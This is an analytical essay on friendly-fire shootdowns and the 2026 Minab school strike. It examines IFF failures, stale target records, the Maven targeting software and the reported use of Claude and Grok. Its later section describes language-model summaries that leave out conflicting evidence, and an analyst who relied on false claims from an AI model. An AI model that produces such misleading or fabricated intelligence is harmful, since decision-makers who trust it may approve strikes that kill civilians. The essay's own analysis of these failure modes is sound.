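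The jets were approaching the carrier to land, which was further evidence that they were friendly. The people guiding them in must have known they were still flying, so somebody on the Gettysburg could have radioed the carrier to ask which aircraft had yet to land, without relying on IFF. But voice communication was also poor that night. Some messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and the two ships gave aircrews conflicting information.

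The evidence was clearer still after the first shot, because the shout over the voice circuit came from a source independent of the display. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. That was far too late for the second jet, since the missile was on its way within about a minute. To save that crew, someone had to stop the next shot within seconds of hearing the call. The delay was potentially more serious for the third aircraft.

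### The finding against the captain

The investigators concluded that Captain Justin Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also wrote that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented it. In their view, Hodges had lost awareness of the situation, his team could not help him regain it, and earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had limited his options.

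In a passage quoted by TWZ, the investigators counted the equipment faults and the crew's poor proficiency among the grounds for the finding, rather than simply as an excuse, because the captain had been able to understand and mitigate both. This is reasonable, because a captain whose IFF is unreliable should not treat a missing reply as strong evidence. The investigators also found that information about the failures had not properly reached those higher in the chain of command. Hodges was responsible for making sure that it did, and this failing is separate from misjudging a contact.

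The decision is easier to defend than the wording makes it seem, if he had to make it at once. If a cruise missile would kill 37 sailors, as many as died on USS Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill two aviators, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a missile is above about 5%. In the invented example, the chance that an unmarked contact is a missile exceeds 5% even when the crew knows that IFF is down.

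The strongest reason for the finding is therefore that he could have asked the carrier before firing. The investigators wrote that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown. If there was time to ask, it was wrong to fire first. But the same criticism applies to everyone else who could have asked or intervened, including the admiral commanding the strike group, who the investigators thought should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

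They also blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members challenging a decision that looks wrong and persisting until someone responds. On the Vincennes, nobody had followed up one officer's warning about an airliner. On the Gettysburg, sailors who did not know that IFF was down had less reason to object, because their displays supported the captain's decision.

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. That is fair, but the error was unusual because it didn't involve a convincing but false friendly or hostile reply. The crew trusted the equipment to mark every friendly aircraft, so they took a missing mark as evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. Training could have taught them to question this, but the ship had spent little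 time with the group. One strike group official told investigators that he would have liked more than two days of sailing together before the deployment, with time to try things and change what didn't work.

The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor joint training, a lack of backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion in the group, but does not mention the equipment. TWZ reports that since the shootdown the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. The Navy probably would not have spent that money across the fleet if it thought one captain's judgement was the main problem.

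Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had accumulated from the group's equipment and skill level. That accumulated risk explains more than the verdict on the captain does, because each fault might have been manageable alone, but together they removed several of the checks crews normally use to catch one another's errors.

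Hodges left his command in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the released report does not say whether it was a punishment. A Navy official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* said the measures taken against those involved could range from requalifying for a watch position to proceedings under military law.

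### The F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, two days after the American war with Iran began, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the American military command for the region, says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

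It is less certain what fired. The Wall Street Journal, citing three people familiar with initial reports, said it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. TWZ could not confirm this but thought the damage to one of the downed aircraft fitted an air-to-air attack. An official cited in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) said several Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before the shootdown.

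Both types of aircraft carry IFF, but it did not prevent the shootdown. The F-15Es may not have replied, the Kuwaiti equipment may not have received or displayed the replies, or the person who fired may not have checked. Each would need a different remedy, and no published finding shows which occurred. The Congressional Research Service was still updating the list of losses in *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* in September, but the list cited only CENTCOM's original statement on the three jets.

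Within days of the Kuwait incident, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to worries about AI weapons, although it said nobody knew whether software or people were at fault. It described a Kuwaiti Patriot battery as the most likely culprit. There is no public evidence that AI chose the targets, or that Iran planted false tracks or identities.

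### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

Even less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December 2026, after Iranian drone and missile launches. Two days later, CENTCOM gave a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, Reuters). Rescuers recovered the pilot in good condition, and a full investigation is under way.

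Slayton (2026) wrote in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. An unnamed American official told the Associated Press that American forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, but Iranian accounts conflicted and CENTCOM has not named the type.

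The same day, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". The new term is no more specific about the cause. A pilot might have misidentified the F-16, selected the wrong track, or fired at a drone with a missile that then homed in on the jet. A better identity label would necessarily have helped only in the first case.

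All three incidents followed drone or missile attacks. Those attacks are a weak basis for explaining the two incidents from 2026, but they are relevant to how crews should judge an unknown contact. An attack puts more enemy objects in the air, but it may also bring more friendly aircraft, as it did when commanders reassigned the Truman's strike jets. The odds that an unknown contact is hostile may therefore rise less than a crew under attack would expect.

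### Showing the health of each source

The Gettysburg's crew needed a display that distinguished "this contact did not answer the IFF query" from "we cannot tell whether it answered". The nearest entries in the European track format are "no query sent" and "no reply", and neither shows that the receiving equipment is faulty. When IFF fails, every contact whose label depends on it should change appearance, perhaps to a symbol marked "IFF unavailable". If the only warning were a light on a separate panel, each sailor would have to remember what the light meant for every symbol.

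Equipment that checks only its own electronics may not detect IFF replies assigned to the wrong tracks. A better test uses aircraft that the crew has identified by other means. The ship's helicopter was landing that night, so the crew knew where it was and could have compared its position with its IFF reply on the screen.

The test becomes powerful with several such aircraft. If each normally fails to answer 2% of the time and their failures are independent, all four of a group of four would be silent about once in six million checks. A fault in the ship's own equipment would be a far more likely cause of that silence. A display could run this comparison continuously and show the result as "3 of 12 known friendly aircraft answering".

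Displays should also show the history of intermittent faults. An indicator that showed Link 16 as connected at 23:25 would have been correct but misleading. The crew would have learned more from "down for three hours, restored at 21:00, aircraft position reports incomplete". A map of sensor coverage, which would also help to expose false ships, should show when reduced coverage was restored in an area, so that operators do not mistake a track appearing there for an object that has just been launched.

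If IFF fails every day, sailors will get used to seeing these warnings and may stop noticing them. The warnings would be more useful if they changed what the crew had to do, for example by requiring a voice check with the carrier before anyone fired at an unmarked contact near the carrier's landing path. But an adversary who learned of that rule could jam IFF to gain time, so the captain would need authority to skip the check when a missile was only seconds away.

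No published trial has tested such a display on a watch team. The display would have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the missing replies meant little, but not that aircraft were still waiting to land. For that, it would also need a running count of friendly aircraft in the air, supplied by the carrier and marked with the time of its last update.

### Handing over known faults

If only the outgoing operator knows about a fault, the next team won't know about it unless they are told. At every watch change, the outgoing team should therefore go through each source of identity and say whether it is working, when it last failed and what they have been using instead. They should also point out the contacts they could not identify and say how many friendly aircraft are still flying. The incoming team should repeat this back, because a sailor watching a busy screen can easily say "understood" without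 taking it in.

The display should keep the same list, so that the information is not lost if the conversation is rushed. It could show an open IFF fault until a technician closed it, and require each new operator to acknowledge the fault before taking control. Supervisors would still need to ask what the fault meant for the contacts on the screen.

The Gettysburg's teams changed over while aircraft were returning from combat, when the incoming operators had the least time to build their own picture of the situation. Waiting until the last jet had landed would have kept the more experienced team in place, but those sailors had already spent hours defending the group, and the investigators thought that fatigue may have contributed. Keeping both teams on watch for the landings would reduce some of this trade-off between experience and fatigue, if the ship had enough qualified people.

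Reports of faults also have to reach other ships and the commanders who decide how to use the ships. The strike group left the IFF failures largely unaddressed for weeks, although the affected ship was in charge of the group's air defence. An admiral who knows that this ship cannot reliably recognise friendly aircraft can assign air defence to another ship, have returning jets follow an agreed route, or forbid the ship to fire near that route without his permission.

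## Maven and the strike on the school at Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, an American strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once stood inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the target records apparently still treated it as part of the base. Unlike the moving aircraft that the Gettysburg's crew misjudged in the middle of a battle, the school had stood in the same place for years and had its own website.

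American commanders were using the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Whether Maven contributed to the error is still disputed, partly because the Pentagon has not published its findings.

### What Maven does

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, built Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program for data fusion and decision support. Senior officials said it identified the most important targets and helped choose the weapons. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping within one program, in minutes rather than hours or days.

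The best-known figures on staffing and accuracy come from an American Army corps that tried Maven before the war. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study (Probasco, 2024), reports the corps's estimate that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Manson, 2024) reports that soldiers recognised a tank correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's software, or less than 30% in snow. With Maven, one officer could approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, cutting the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds.

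The staffing and speed figures measure output, so a staff that quickly approved wrong targets would score just as well. The recognition rates are more informative, but they are for tanks, predate the war by two years, and have little bearing on Minab. Software that finds every building in a satellite image may still be unable to tell a school from a barracks, so the software or its user has to take the building's purpose from an existing record.

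American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war, and the total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former American official who now studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on each target. He also warned that a design flaw can have outsized effects when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

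People still approve the targets. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but that explains little about the strike. In 2003 a Patriot crew fired at a Tornado jet because they accepted the software's label. An officer who approves a building as a target based on an old label is in much the same position.

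### What the images and the damage show

Satellite images provide the firmest evidence about the site. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried an analysis of them. 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, summarised CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, and CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) did the same for later American reports. Together they give this history:

| Date of image | What it showed |
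|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | A fence between them, and a separate entrance to the school |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area, visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Brightly coloured walls and a football pitch |
| 2022 | New walls around another building, now a medical clinic |
| December 2025 | Many people, apparently playing, in the schoolyard |

The base was still a lawful military target, and the school was less than 100 yards from it, according to Air Force Times. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, one of them at the school. That pattern looks more like a planned attack on a whole compound than a single stray missile.

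The number of deaths is less certain. O'Connor gives 156 civilians, including 120 children, and a United Nations mission counted 157 dead. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it was responsible is strong. Cohen's sources said the military's first two damage assessments, both finished within a week, indicated that an American strike had hit the school. In March President Donald Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, the type of missile involved. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused the strike. He also said, without offering evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Anyone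 can easily dismiss genuine evidence this way, by suggesting that it might be fabricated.

### What officials have told reporters

The fullest accounts of the cause come from officials who spoke anonymously. In July, CNN's sources blamed haste, saying that senior Pentagon officials had pressed for targets as the war approached. Analysts therefore updated the records of missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats first. They left many lower-priority records unchanged, including some based on information about ten years old.

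袁 reports that two target databases, MIDB and MARS, carried clear warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two of Cohen's sources said commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff used to prepare targets.

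In September American media reported that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, also describes the missed note and the separate systems as the two central failures investigators found.

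The September reports also describe over-reliance on AI. According to CCTV, officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. Palantir's spokesman replied that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

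If both sides are describing the system accurately, the staff made an error of omission by relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. A missing flag is evidence that a record is sound only if the software looks for old records. If it doesn't, a record from 2013 is as likely to appear without a flag as one from last week, so the missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help tell them apart. The missing friendly labels on the Gettysburg's screens meant little for a similar reason.

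The July and September accounts are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A general warning that Iranian records were out of date should have been enough to delay the strike, with or without AI. Planners could have learned exactly what was wrong with this record from the 2019 note, but only if someone had connected the two systems or searched both. The commanders who bypassed the warnings did not need Maven to know that the data were old. The staff who trusted Maven may have been other people further down the chain who never saw the warnings.

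Officials cited by Bloomberg also blamed staffing cuts, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the administration, and the headline goes further than the findings it describes, in which AI is one of several causes.

### Whether AI chose the school

EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Earlier, less than two weeks after the strike, The New York Times (2026) reported that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and a common kind of human error more likely. Semafor's sources had also blamed people rather than AI.

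The later reporting deserves somewhat more weight because it draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's review, though they too were anonymous and some may have had colleagues to protect. The accounts also conflict less than their headlines suggest. If a database listed the building as part of a naval base, Maven could have recommended it as a target without malfunctioning. O'Connor reports that former officials believed the AI systems largely performed as programmed. Admiral Crowe wrote something similar about Aegis in 1988.

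In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in 2015 and killed at least 42 people, and the other hit misidentified people in 2021 and killed 10 civilians. The comparison is a good reason not to treat AI as a necessary cause of such errors, but software can still make them more frequent. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that type of error.

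The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. The Decoder says Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

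At least one model besides Claude was in use. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government said in court it had used AI from Elon Musk's company to enable strikes on Iran. There is no public record of which models, if any, processed the information on Minab. A log showing this would settle much of the argument, and investigators may well have one.

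### The unpublished inquiry

A general from outside Central Command led the Pentagon's investigation and, according to members of Congress, submitted a first version in April. Central Command then kept it. An American official told Cohen the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more study.

Cohen's other sources were more critical. They said the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally have carried out a third, much fuller review of the intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered one. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review. The sources also said Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. If so, officers who were still choosing targets from the same databases could not learn from the error.

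In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff the report would be withheld until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November. Until it does, the ignored warnings, the missed note and the reliance on Maven remain claims by unnamed officials, although several news organisations have reported them in similar terms.

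### How an old record comes to look current

A target record is much like a track for a stationary object. It holds a position and an identity, and one can be much older than the other.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst in 2013 draws a line around a compound and labels everything inside it a naval base. Years later, fusion software imports the record from a database and draws a symbol on the current map. Someone calls up a satellite image from the previous week, which confirms that a building stands exactly where the record puts it, but nobody has checked since 2013 what the building is for. A ranking program then gives the building a priority because the record labels it part of a naval base, and a planning tool proposes a weapon.

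The officer who reviews the target now sees a database entry, a recent image, a priority and a proposed weapon, all consistent with one another. Only the 2013 label describes the building's purpose. The priority and the weapon were calculated from that label, so they don't independently confirm it, as the displays at the four command posts in 1979 didn't confirm one another. The image adds no evidence about that purpose unless somebody compares it with an older one and asks why there is now a fence.

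The chance that a label is wrong depends heavily on its age. If 2% of the buildings on a target list change their use each year (an invented rate), a label has about a 0.5% chance of being wrong after three months and an 18% chance after ten years. In a list of 1,000 targets, with 300 labels that are ten years old and 700 that are three months old, about 55 of the old labels would be wrong, but only three or four of the recent ones. An officer who knew the dates could check the old labels first. Without the dates, every label would appear to have the same 6% or so chance of being wrong, and checking a random sample would miss most of the errors.

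Nobody has shown that this happened at Minab. The public accounts do not describe what the officers who approved the strike saw on their screens. The staff who expected Maven to flag old data may have seen no sign of the record's age on the display, or they may have overlooked a date that was there. The New Arab's report of alerts within the targeting platform suggests that at least one display carried a warning. Semafor gives some support to the first possibility. It argues that reviewers who had only outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

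A better display would show the date a sensor last saw each building and the date an analyst last confirmed its use. A general warning on every Iranian record is much less helpful, because a hurried commander can't tell from it which records are most likely to be wrong. In the example, a warning limited to ten-year-old labels would still mark 300 targets. If comparing old and new images of each target took 20 minutes, checking them all would take 100 hours, or four hours for 25 analysts. Maven is supposed to save far more time than that, so analysts could do the check in the time saved, but commanders may prefer to use that time on more targets.

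### What language models add

When a language model summarizes a long target file in one paragraph, the summary may hide the file's weaknesses. For the imaginary compound, it might read, "Naval facility. Imagery from last week confirms the structure is intact." Both statements have a basis in the file, but a reader would naturally assume that the compound's use was also confirmed last week. A table with an empty "use last confirmed" column would show that this date is missing, while a prose summary can omit it without leaving a visible gap.

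A summary can omit conflicting evidence for two reasons. The model may have the evidence and leave it out, which *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* warns can happen when a model has a narrow task. For example, a model told to describe a site's military value may not mention a football pitch. Or the model may never receive the evidence. The 2019 note on Minab was in a separate system, so even a perfect summary of the main database would have lacked it. Connecting the systems would fix only the second problem, since a summary could still omit one analyst's note when dozens of entries repeat the old label.

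There is no public evidence that an AI-written summary misled anyone at Minab. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, reports a different case, in which a person wrote an intelligence analysis that relied on false claims from an AI model. The headline's claim about war is hard to assess from outside. The case is still relevant because once a human analyst has signed a document, the next reader has no obvious reason to suspect that its facts came from a model. If another model then summarises the document, its output may look like independent support for the first model's claims.

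The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Experiments so far offer little help with this problem. The 2025 test of West Point cadets used simple advice on the identity of aircraft, without written summaries or fabricated inputs. The drone study that compared a chat interface with a dashboard did include attacks, but its operators were looking for intrusions and so had reason to expect deception. Neither study tested whether an officer reading a fluent summary of a target file would notice that one of its sources was false.

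Some safeguards would be simple to try. A summary could begin with the oldest fact its conclusion depends on, then list anything in the file that contradicts it, with a link to each original record. Software could take the dates directly from the records so that the model couldn't blur them. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

These safeguards would do much less against fabrication. An adversary who plants a report will usually make it recent, so a reader who has learned to distrust old records may trust it more. An adversary could also plant signs of a school to protect a military site. Hegseth alleged in March that Iran was using schools to launch attacks, and if officers take that possibility seriously, they may discount genuine signs of a school. A better check for a file like Minab's is how many separate sources support the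 building's present use. Years of images and the school's own website all indicated that the building was a school, and faking them all would have been very hard.
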